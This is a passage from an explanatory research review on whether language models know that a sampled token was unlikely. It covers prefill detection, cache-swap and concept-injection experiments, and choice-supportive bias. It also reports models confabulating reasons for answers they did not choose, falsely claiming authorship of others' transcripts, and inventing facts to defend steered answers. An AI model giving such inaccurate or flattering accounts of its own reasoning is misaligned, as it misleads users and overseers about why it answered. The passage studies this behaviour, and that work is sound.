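Removing text from the context has a larger effect. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and a service may hide that working from the user and delete it before the next turn. Hydari and Iqbal list changes in how a system assembles the context among the reasons an apparently repeated request isn't the same one. Suppose the model had compared the botanical and culinary definitions in its hidden working and ended with "I'll go with the botanical definition". After that sentence, "No" might have had a probability of 0.99. With the working gone, both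 the cache and a rerun would reflect only the visible conversation, where "No" has a probability of 0.48. That is the correct probability for an answer given without any working, but the sampler never drew from that distribution.

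## Whether a model can tell that its own token was unlikely

Traces of the original prediction remain in the key-value cache. A model that has just written *Emma* could therefore detect, in principle, that *Pride and Prejudice* had been more likely. Several experiments suggest that some models do detect such mismatches, but most of these experiments used text that the model would almost never have produced itself.

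### A signal that tracks surprise

An unlikely token affects what a model predicts next. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this by giving Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a fixed context and recording the entropy $H$ of its next-token distribution. They then appended one token from that distribution and recorded the entropy $H'$ of the next prediction. They tried tokens at 20 probability ranks in each context. In one context, the most probable token was "were", and less probable ones included "lived" and "built".

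A surprise of 3 nats is normal when a model is choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, but remarkable when it is nearly certain. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore compared the surprise $S$ of the appended token with the entropy. They call $(S-H)/H$ the relative excess surprise, and found an approximately linear relationship:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope $a$ was similar for the chat model in a chat, the chat model on web text, and the base model on web text. The constant $\beta$ was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in a chat. So in a chat, the model becomes more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Its uncertainty rises only if the token is much more surprising than expected.

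The relative excess surprise is about 0.06 for the near tie and about 25 for the unlikely draw. Multiplying the equation by $H$ gives the change in nats:

$$H'-H \approx a\,(S-H) + \beta H$$

The excess $S-H$ is 0.04 nats for "No" and 3.37 nats for *Emma*, so the surprise term is 81 times as large for the novel. After "No", the negative term $\beta H$ probably outweighs the surprise term, and the model would continue with more certainty than before. The relative excess surprise would have been hardly different, at −0.06, if the sampler had drawn "Yes". This signal could therefore flag *Emma* but would barely respond to the tomato answer.

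Plain surprise might work slightly better. The surprise of "No", 0.73 nats, is high for a chat, where most positions have an entropy close to zero. But surprise depends only on the probability of the drawn token. "No" would have the same surprise if it had been the most likely token, with a probability of 0.48, and fifty other tokens had shared the rest. To recognise a near tie, the model would also need the probability of the runner-up.

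Asvin G. and Lindsey also looked for the signal inside the network. They sorted Llama's internal states by how surprising the latest token was and averaged the states in each group. The averages lay along a curve, in order from low surprise to high. Pushing the model's states toward the high-surprise end raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them toward the low-surprise end lowered it. So the network uses this information when it predicts the next token.

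The same method produced a curve for the entropy of the upcoming prediction, but pushing the states along it had little effect. Across a range of 0.93 nats, the actual entropy in a chat changed by only 0.04 nats. A third curve tracked the entropy of the distribution that the latest token came from. The state at "No" may therefore hold some trace of the near tie, but the steering test for entropy covered only the upcoming prediction, so it is unclear whether the network uses that trace.

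The effect of a mismatch can last well beyond one token. When Asvin G. and Lindsey started Llama's answer to "Think of a food" with "Haggis is", the rest of the answer had a higher average entropy than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. The same happened with all eight topics they tried. A model that had drawn *Emma* might likewise write the rest of its recommendation from flatter distributions, which the user would not see.

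### Comparing the text with a stored intention

Llama appears to rely on a separate mechanism to tell a user that something was odd than to change the entropy of the next token. Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response, and asked it to answer a question, look for signs of a prefill and end with a verdict.

The questions came in pairs, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". Because both questions in a pair had the same number of tokens, researchers could replace the cached keys and values of one user message with those of the other without changing the text of the conversation.

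In one version of the test, Llama chose a food freely and correctly reported that there had been no prefill. When cache entries from the haggis question were swapped in, it called its own answer a prefill. The swap had this effect in all eight topics for at least one timing.

In the reverse test, researchers prefilled an opening about haggis after the general question, and Llama judged that it was prefilled. Across the five topics tested this way, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. After the researchers swapped in the cache entries from the question about haggis, or from the equivalent question in the other topics, that probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

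The model probably stores something like an intended topic in the cache for the user's message and bases its verdict on whether the answer fits that topic. The swap still worked when Asvin G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before Llama began its analysis. So the model seems to make the comparison when it gives its verdict, not while it writes the answer.

To see whether the surprise signal was involved, they split the effect of the swap into the part that lay along the surprise and entropy curves and the remainder. The first part left the verdict unchanged when applied alone, while the remainder alone reproduced the full effect.

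Llama's explanations for its verdicts were less reliable than the verdicts. In one transcript, it correctly reported that a description of the colour blue had been prefilled, and explained that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. The instructions had suggested looking at phrasing and style. But the cache swaps could reverse a verdict without changing the answer's style.

In the Austen example, the cached question would presumably favour *Pride and Prejudice*, so a similar comparison might reveal that *Emma* didn't fit. The model might still wrongly call the title a prefill, since the network processes sampled and prefilled tokens the same way. In the tomato example, the cached question may support "Yes" and "No" about equally, in which case either answer fits and there is no single intention to compare with.

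### The "bread" experiment

Anthropic's Claude models show a similar dependence on earlier internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Claude a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and prefilled the reply with a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident, Claude usually called it an accident.

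Lindsey then repeated the conversation but changed Claude's internal states. To get a pattern that represented bread, Lindsey recorded the states produced by "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. When Lindsey added this pattern to the states before the prefilled reply, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intentional and invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one published example, the reason was so strange that Claude backed away from it.

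The full experiment used 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Lindsey had another Claude model judge whether each reply described the word as accidental. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also includes trials with the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the disturbance alone didn't cause the effect. The matching pattern reduced the number of such replies more than this control did, most strongly in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Adding the matching pattern after the prefilled word, on the tokens of the question about intent, had no similar effect, so the result depended on the state of the network before the word appeared.

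Attention could carry out this check fairly simply, with the query representing the word in the reply and the key representing the word the model had been about to say. Lindsey proposes this as a candidate mechanism, but notes that a model could also work out again what it would have said. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because if the stored states of the sentence suggest bread, a new calculation that reads those states would also favour "bread". In both cases, Claude's reply depended on stored states and not only on the text, which was the same throughout.

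A random word is much easier to detect than *Emma*. A word with a probability of one in a million has a surprise of 13.8 nats, compared with 3.5 for *Emma*, and top-p sampling would normally remove it. The prefills in Llama's tests fitted the question but named a different topic from the one Llama had planned. Success with such clear mismatches doesn't establish that a model would notice a token sampled at 3 percent probability, and it is even weaker evidence that a model would notice one sampled at 48 percent.

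### What an internal alarm can convey

A model may detect that something is wrong without being able to identify what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, told two large open models that a researcher might inject a "thought", then added patterns for 821 concepts to their internal states. Depending on the layer, a Qwen model reported an injection in up to 54 percent of its coherent responses but named the right concept in no more than 14 percent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 percent were "apple".

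They also replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok.", with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." This helped the models name injected concepts more than it helped them detect injections, which suggests that they took the name partly from the text. Neither model reported an injected thought when "Bread." appeared without an injection, so an odd word in the model's own turn wasn't enough to prompt a report.

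If unlikely tokens work the same way, a model might detect that *Emma* was out of place but be unable to recover the title it had given a higher probability. It could still name *Pride and Prejudice*, because that is a good guess for anyone who knows Austen's novels.

A model may also detect that something is unusual without identifying the source. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, with no change to its internal states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these trials as injections. They still failed to tell the two apart when the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a third answer. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general. If so, a strange question, a prefill and an unlikely sampled token could all produce the same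 report.

However, a general alarm doesn't explain the "bread" result very well. There, adding a disturbance made Claude less likely to call the word an accident, and a matching disturbance had a larger effect than an unrelated one. That looks more like Claude comparing the word with an earlier prediction.

### How often models notice replaced text

Larger tests better show how reliable these abilities are. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) began with questions about everyday preferences, such as tea or coffee. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven paraphrases. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and asked the model whether any of its earlier output was a prefill.

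Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of these prefills, depending on where the inserted text appeared, and never flagged its own text by mistake. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95 percent of prefills in its reasoning. It also often returned to its usual preference without reporting a prefill. For example, after a prefilled opening in favour of blockbuster games, it ended up leaning toward indie games. A model that had sampled *Emma* might also return to *Pride and Prejudice* later in its answer, which would hint to the user that *Emma* was an unlikely choice even if the model didn't say so.

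Because of how its questions were selected, the test covers situations like the Austen question and leaves out almost all near ties. If each paraphrase were an independent draw with the same probabilities, a question as evenly balanced as the tomato one would pass the filter less than 2 percent of the time, while one with a 0.97 preference for one answer would pass 81 percent of the time.

Even the resemblance to the Austen question is limited. The prefilled openings were about 25 words long, so at an average of 1 nat per word, their total surprise would be 25 nats, seven times that of *Emma*. They could also differ in style from the model's own writing. When Wang and colleagues had a different model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often. An unlikely token that the model sampled itself provides no such clue, because the model writes everything before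 and after it in its own style.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues compared 14 models on the same 2,772 items, built from 198 conversations. In each item, one assistant turn was either the original or a replacement from another source, and the model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that someone had tampered with the turn. They scored these ratings by AUROC, the chance that a random replaced turn gets a higher rating than a random original one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They also asked the models to pick out the replaced sentences, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms.

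| Model | Detecting a replaced turn (AUROC) | Locating the sentences (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.34 | 0.42 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AUROC of the 14 models, but it was poor at locating the replaced sentences. Finding a single unlikely token within a sentence would be even harder. Several older GPT models scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the replacements as less suspicious than the originals.

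This experiment makes comparisons between models fairer, but it is less relevant to whether a model can tell that its own token was unlikely. The conversations came from public collections, so the tested models generally had not written the original turns either. They could succeed by noticing that one turn didn't match the others, without remembering an earlier prediction.

When Wang and colleagues asked models to continue the conversations, without asking about tampering, every model mentioned it in less than 1 percent of its responses. A user who doesn't ask whether something was odd is therefore unlikely to hear about it.

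When models judge whether they wrote a longer transcript of software work, the available clues can mislead them. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw a successful coding session by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and claimed it as its own, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." Several models were more likely to claim successful work than failures. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said it had not written one transcript, but it based this on hidden formatting tags that the test software had inserted by accident. In these cases, the models seem to have judged authorship from evidence in the transcript, much as an outside reader would.

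### Inference from the model's own text

A model's apparent knowledge of its sampler's settings can have the same explanation. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

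Both answers were correct, although the network never receives the temperature. The temperature affected the sentence the model wrote, and the model answered by judging that sentence. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection, because the report is accurate and a causal chain connects it to the temperature setting. They don't extend this to Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem. Gemini falsely claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, and the rest of its account was probably an imitation of how people describe writing.

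*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too broad. If someone's temperature is taken while they sleep and they are shown the thermometer when they wake, they can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who reads it. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation.

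Song and colleagues set four GPT and Gemini models to temperatures from 0 to 2, then asked them to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences and report the temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The researchers also compared each model's judgement of its own sentence with the judgements of other models that saw the same prompt and sentence. Models were no more accurate about their own sentences than other models were, and accuracy was no better than chance in either case.

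This is strong evidence against privileged access to temperature but weaker evidence about token probabilities, because the network stores nothing about the temperature, while its prediction in favour of *Pride and Prejudice* leaves traces in the cache. The "bread" experiment and the cache swaps also pass a test that the temperature reports fail: an outsider who read only the text could not have predicted the change in verdict, because the text stayed the same.

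Artificial changes to the cache show that stored states can affect a report, but not how much those states contribute in an ordinary conversation, where the text also provides clues. A model's report that it would normally recommend *Pride and Prejudice* may come from its earlier prediction, from answering the question again, or from general knowledge about popular novels. A good inference may be enough for a user who wants to know what the model would output next time.

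Near ties are harder to infer from the text. Another reader could recognise that it's debatable whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable, but couldn't tell whether a particular model was split 0.52 to 0.48 or 0.90 to 0.10. Privileged access to its own probabilities would help a model most in these cases, but they are also where the prefill experiments offer the least evidence of such access.

There is also little evidence that models can deliberately control such hidden states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) had four open models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them a score calculated from their internal states. The models were supposed to raise the score but couldn't change the text. Some effects were statistically significant, but small and inconsistent. In one set of tests, the states drifted in the same direction whether the score rewarded that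 direction, rewarded the opposite one, or was random. Controlling a state is harder than reporting it, so these results don't rule out accurate reports.

### Asking for the probability itself

The most direct test is to ask a model for the token's probability. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) argues that models can't answer such questions accurately without special training, because ordinary training never shows them their internal states. The remedy is to train them on the correct answers, which a program can read from the network as it runs.

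Geiping trained several small open models on questions about particular tokens in a conversation. The questions covered the probability the model had given to the token that came next, the entropy of the prediction, and the most probable token other than the one that followed. In the tomato example, where the model wrote "No", the correct answer to the last question would be "Yes".

Two precautions made it harder to succeed by guessing. Training changes a network's predictions, so Geiping recalculated the correct answers at every step. The training also gave less weight to cases where the most common answer for that token was right. After training on its own conversations and on fixed templates, the main test model could answer most types of question. It easily learned to name the most probable alternative, and its general abilities remained largely intact.

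Geiping's definition requires the report to change with the internal state even when the visible text stays the same, so an answer inferred from the text alone would not count. It doesn't specify how the information travels through the network. The results suggest that models lack this ability partly because they haven't been trained for it. If a model without that training gives a confident figure for the probability of *Emma*, it may just be producing a plausible number.

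The models Geiping tested contain many alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Sometimes two experts were so nearly tied that rounding differences changed the choice from one run to another. In those cases, the trained model could name one of the two, but it could only guess which one the router had selected. In a near tie between tokens, the text already shows which token was chosen, so the model would instead have to recover how close the other one came.

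## Why the explanation defends the token that was drawn

Geiping's experiments suggest that training can teach a model to report how close another token came to being drawn. But a user who asks "Why did you say that?" hasn't asked for a probability, and a model can reply fluently without one. The reply only has to fit the conversation, and if the model's answer was "No", reasons for "No" fit best.

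### What the explanation depends on

Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the answer and $e$ the explanation, and treat the user's request for reasons as fixed. The probability that a conversation contains a particular answer followed by a particular explanation is

$$P(a, e \mid q) = P(a \mid q)\; P(e \mid q, a)$$

Here $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability of the answer, such as 0.48 for "No", and $P(e \mid q, a)$ is the probability of the explanation once that answer is in the text. The sampler draws the answer from $P(a \mid q)$. When the user asks for reasons, it draws the explanation from $P(e \mid q, a)$, one token at a time. The equation allows $P(e \mid q, a)$ to stay the same when $P(a \mid q)$ changes, so the explanation of "No" could be word for word the same whether "No" had a probability of 0.48 or 0.99.

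Similarly, in an election, voters for a party with 3 percent support don't necessarily give weaker reasons than voters for one with 60 percent. Someone who interviews only the small party's voters will hear good reasons to vote for it but won't learn how much support it has.

The two probabilities may still be related, because the same network computes both. The key-value cache also keeps some information about the prediction made before the answer was drawn. So the equation shows only that an explanation need not reflect the probability of the answer, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

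The reasons probably support the answer because of the text the model was trained on. A person who writes "No" and then explains it usually believed "No" beforehand, so the reasons support it. Few writers choose an answer at random and then report the probabilities. A network that learns to predict such text therefore learns that reasons for "No" follow "No".

The finished text also doesn't show how the answer was selected. In part of the equipment-log test, Shkolnikov replaced the sampler with a random selector that returned "Yes" or "No" regardless of the model's probabilities. It returned the false answer about 53 percent of the time, although the models preferred the true one in most cases. If someone had then asked the models for reasons, the models would have explained the selector's choice as their own.

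### Two runs of the tomato question

Suppose a model can defend its tomato answer with either a culinary reason or a botanical one. In the table, $r$ is the sampler's random number. The probabilities of the reasons are illustrative, but they follow the usual pattern, in which the reason matches the answer.

| | Run with $r$ = 0.30 | Run with $r$ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities before the draw | Yes 0.52, No 0.48 | Yes 0.52, No 0.48 |
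| Token drawn | Yes | No |
| Probability of a culinary reason | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a botanical reason | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The model is almost equally likely to give either answer, but once one is in the text, the reason that follows has a probability of 95 percent. Users would see no sign of doubt, whichever answer they got.

Over 1,000 conversations, the model would give the culinary reason about 499 times and the botanical reason about 461 times. Together, the explanations reflect the near tie quite well, but each user reads only one. If "No" had a probability of 0.99 instead, users who got "No" would still see the botanical reason 95% of the time.

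The model might add that cooks would disagree, perhaps because texts about tomatoes often mention both definitions. The remark doesn't show that the probabilities were close, since a model that answers "No" 99 times in 100 could make it too.

### A secret choice that did not exist

Shkolnikov used a guessing game to test the order of choice and explanation, with the same Gemma and Qwen models as in the equipment-log test. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Later, the model had to say which option it had chosen.

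The test program wrote "DONE" itself, so the text and the network's state were the same in every run up to that point, and no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. A model could still have favoured the same option in every run, but the answers were spread across all ten options.

In another version, the sampler picked an option and the program left that choice in the conversation. The model's later preference matched the choice in about 99 percent of branches (separate continuations from the same saved point), which is unsurprising because the model could read the choice. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability.

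Shkolnikov asked "Why did you choose that option?" and required a sentence beginning "I chose index N because", with the number filled in. The explanations named whichever option the sampler had picked. In a control, the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it, that the option was even-numbered, and the models repeated that reason. They also completed the sentence when the text contained no earlier reason to repeat.

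This is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, since a model that has to write "because" can't easily reply that it had no reason. Shkolnikov also scored the explanations only by the option they named, so the experiment doesn't show how confident they sounded.

The game also shows how easily sampled answers can look like a changing belief. Luo and colleagues had asked models about a secret choice at several points in a game and interpreted the changing answers as a drift in belief. In Shkolnikov's version, the answers changed similarly when no choice had been established, but the drift almost disappeared when the prompt stated one.

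### How a visible answer raises confidence

People often value an option more because they chose it, an effect psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, looked for the same effect in language models. In their main test, they asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak was 16.8 or 25.3.

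The model answered "a" or "b" at temperature 1, then received a second prompt that allowed it to change its answer. The first answer was visible in some trials and replaced with "xx" in others. Some second prompts also included advice from a fictitious second model, but the cleanest comparison is between trials without advice, which differed only in whether the first answer was visible.

Kumaran and colleagues didn't ask the model how confident it was. They calculated its confidence from the logits of the two answer letters, using a temperature that made confidence match accuracy as closely as possible. They then compared the final confidence in the first answer with that of an ideal reasoner, who would change it only in response to new information. With the trials sorted into groups by ideal confidence, the overconfidence score is

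$$\text{score} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,(\text{observed}_m - \text{ideal}_m)$$

where $n_m$ is the number of trials in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Without advice, the ideal reasoner keeps its initial confidence. Gemma's score was 0.001 when its answer was hidden and 0.210 when it was visible. Seeing a letter that it had written itself raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points on average.

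Gemma's choices also depended on whether its earlier answer was visible. When the answer was hidden, Gemma changed it more often on questions where it had been less confident. When the answer was visible and there was no advice, Gemma never changed it. If the tomato question worked the same way, a model would repeat its "No" when that answer was visible, but would answer afresh when it was hidden and answer "Yes" about half the time.

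Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations for this:

- To check whether the model was simply copying, they asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer in 74.5 percent of trials, but its own answer in only 8.8 percent.
- To check whether text in the context was outweighing knowledge in the weights, they invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The bias remained, with changes in 17.2 percent of trials when the answer was visible and 33.2 percent when it was hidden.
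- To check whether it mattered whose answer it was, they attributed it to another model of similar size. The bias disappeared. Gemma switched in 33.2 percent of trials when it could see that answer and 31.3 percent when it couldn't.

The test that varied who was said to have given the answer measured changes of mind, not the overconfidence score, so it doesn't directly show that the 21-point rise would also disappear. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports a similar effect on confidence. Six open models assigned up to 26 percent more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence.

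In that comparison, only the speaker changes and the words of the answer stay the same, so the extra confidence may depend on the markers that show whose turn it is. A sampled "No" and a "No" prefilled by a developer both appear in the model's turn, so both should get the same boost. However, Claude doesn't always defend a word in its own turn. It usually disowned the word "bread" when nothing earlier in the conversation had led to it.

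A model's stated confidence may also be biased towards the answer it has already given. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

### False reasons for a wrong first token

True reasons support both answers to the tomato question. But no valid argument from true premises can lead to a false answer, so a model that defends one must state something false or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow.

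Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions they had written to be hard to answer without working them out first. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether a senator from a certain state had attended a certain college, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time, and then explained their answer. GPT-4 got only 16.6 percent right, and ChatGPT 39.9 percent.

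In one case, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In a new conversation, it correctly said that 13 was not a factor of 9,677. When Zhang and colleagues checked the other false explanations the same way, GPT-4 rejected 87 percent of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67 percent. They called these errors snowballed hallucinations, because an early mistake led the model to make further mistakes that it could otherwise recognise.

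The percentages may overstate how well the models could recognise false claims. The right response in this check was always to reject the claim, so a model that generally tended to say "No" would also do well. Even so, GPT-4 accepted the false factorisation when it supported an earlier answer and rejected it when it didn't.

The main experiment used greedy decoding, so each wrong first token ("Yes" or "No") was the model's most probable one. Error rates were similar at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. The experiment therefore shows how an answer affects its explanation, but not whether the effect is weaker for an improbable answer.

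Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors, including all of those about senators. Current reasoning models do this routinely, so the original test is now mainly of historical interest. But one mistake in the reasoning can still lead to another. In one example, ChatGPT listed three flights from a city that had only two, then based its next step on the flight that didn't exist.

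*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) later found a similar effect in longer texts by checking individual factual claims in answers from open models of several sizes. In the Qwen3 family, the chance that an unsupported claim would follow a supported one fell from 74 percent in the smallest model to 29 percent in the model with 8 billion parameters. After an unsupported claim, the chance of another was 1.08 times as high in the smallest model and 1.71 times as high, or about 50 percent, in the larger one.

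False claims could also cluster because some subjects are harder than others. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. A difficult passage within an otherwise easy answer could still cause it.

The model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, rose at the start of an unsupported claim but halved within one token, while its disagreement with a larger model took three to five tokens to halve. The model can therefore assign high probabilities to tokens that continue a false claim, because the claim is now part of the text it is continuing.

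Chakrabarti then used a program to intervene after one unsupported claim and before the next. The program compared the model's token probabilities with a larger model's and lowered the probability of tokens on which the two differed unusually, while keeping the average difference the same. This prevented between 21 and 60 percent of the second errors. But the program relied on the larger model's probabilities for each token, so the result doesn't show how many of those errors the earlier claim had caused.

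### Choice blindness in people and models

People also defend choices they didn't make, an effect called choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and many who missed a swap gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

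In an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. Instead, they pointed to differences that didn't exist. So people, like language models, can confidently explain a choice and miss its cause.

Wu repeated the swap with text. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses, chose the better one and explained their choice. In 200 trials, the page showed the rejected response as the one they had selected, and participants noticed only 9 percent of the swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the rejected response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

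Wu also tested 15 language models. Each model compared two responses, chose one and gave its reasons. The user then calmly congratulated the model on choosing the other response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models almost always corrected the user, accepting the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of trials. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent of trials.

In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen response B and called response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When the user then said it had chosen A, the model argued that A was clear and relevant and that B introduced a confusing tangent.

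The models had an advantage over the human participants because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them give only a letter in the first turn, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, even though its chosen letter was still in the conversation. One model accepted the statement less often, and six almost never accepted it, with or without the reasons.

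Wu reports that models were more likely to accept the false statement when their first preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human choice in the dataset, and didn't measure strength from token probabilities. A model could have given such a choice a probability of 0.99, so the finding may not apply to near ties.

When the sampler draws *Emma*, the model is more like the people in the face experiment. The title appears in the model's turn as its answer, and no visible record shows that *Pride and Prejudice* was the most probable answer. The nine models that corrected the user had such a record. The near tie differs from both cases because there was no choice before the draw for the sampler to reverse.

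### Answers settled before the reasoning begins

Sometimes an explanation leaves out a cause other than chance. The network's internal computation may determine the answer before the network writes any reasons. Changing the random number would then rarely change the answer, but the reasons could still be unrelated to what produced that answer.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early decisions in five small open models. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. At the last token before the reasoning, the researchers averaged the network's states separately for questions that ended in "yes" and questions that ended in "no". The difference between the averages gave a direction:

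$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

For new questions, they measured how closely the state at that token pointed in this direction and used the result to predict the final answer. On three of the four tasks, the AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. The models sampled their reasoning at a temperature of 0.7. If random draws had often decided the answers, a measurement made before the reasoning could not have predicted them so well.

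Logical deduction was the exception, with scores between 0.69 and 0.88. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on that task. More of the computation apparently took place during the reasoning, where a sampled token could still affect the answer.

To test whether the direction influenced the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the network's state while the model wrote:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

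A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". These changes often reversed correct answers, and more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. In some cases, the model then invented facts that supported the new answer. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that an implausible sentence about sport was plausible. In other cases, the model stated true facts but gave an answer that didn't follow from them.

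The change to the network's state caused the Messi answer, but the reasoning didn't mention it. In the tomato example, the explanation leaves out the random number. The two explanations may look equally confident, but if the question were repeated, most runs would give the same answer if the model strongly favored it, and would split if two answers were nearly tied.

Both causes can affect the same question. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions with opposite correct answers. In one pair, the first question was whether the Ajay River in India was south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second was whether the salt flat was south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "No" to the first question in 198 of 200 runs, and in a published example it correctly compared the two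 hemispheres. It also answered "No" to the second question in 126 of 200 runs, and in the published example it argued that "south of" had no useful meaning for places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues attribute such contradictions mainly to a hidden preference for "Yes" or "No" on certain types of question. They found that the network partly encoded this preference before the reasoning began. They don't rule out that different wording could also lead a model to recall different facts. But a fixed preference doesn't explain why Gemini answered the reversed question differently in different runs, so the random draws mattered for that question too.

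By a strict criterion, contradictions of this kind appeared in 13.5 percent of 4,834 question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and in 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These figures describe reasoning that the models wrote before answering, so they aren't error rates for explanations written after the answer.

A more direct test would sample both answers to the same question, ask for reasons after each and compare how confident the reasons sound. Repeating this across many questions would show whether explanations become more cautious as the answer's probability falls. Arcuschin and colleagues reversed the question instead. Shkolnikov collected explanations for different draws from one prompt, but recorded only the options that the explanations named.

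### When trusting an earlier answer is reasonable

A model may have good reason to trust its earlier answer. A person who spent an hour on a calculation last week can rely on the result without remembering every step. Similarly, a reasoning model may have worked through a question in text that the service later deleted, in which case the answer is evidence about the missing work.

Suppose the model would give "No" a probability of 0.48 without any working, and that its hidden working gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whichever answer is right. Treating 0.48 as the chance that "No" is correct, Bayes' rule gives the probability after seeing that the working ended in "No":

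$$\frac{0.48 \times 0.90}{0.48 \times 0.90 + 0.52 \times 0.10} \approx 0.89$$

Here a large rise in confidence is justified. But if the sampler drew "No" directly from the near tie, the draw added only a random number, which gives no information about tomatoes, so the probability that "No" is correct should stay at 0.48. The model may see the same text in both cases, so a general habit of trusting earlier answers would help in the first case and mislead in the second.

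Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models may treat their earlier answers as a substitute for the evidence behind them. But Gemma had answered immediately with a letter, so there was no hidden working behind the answer. When the researchers hid that letter, Gemma's confidence returned almost exactly to its original level. The model could recover its original prediction from the question alone, so the visible letter added no evidence.

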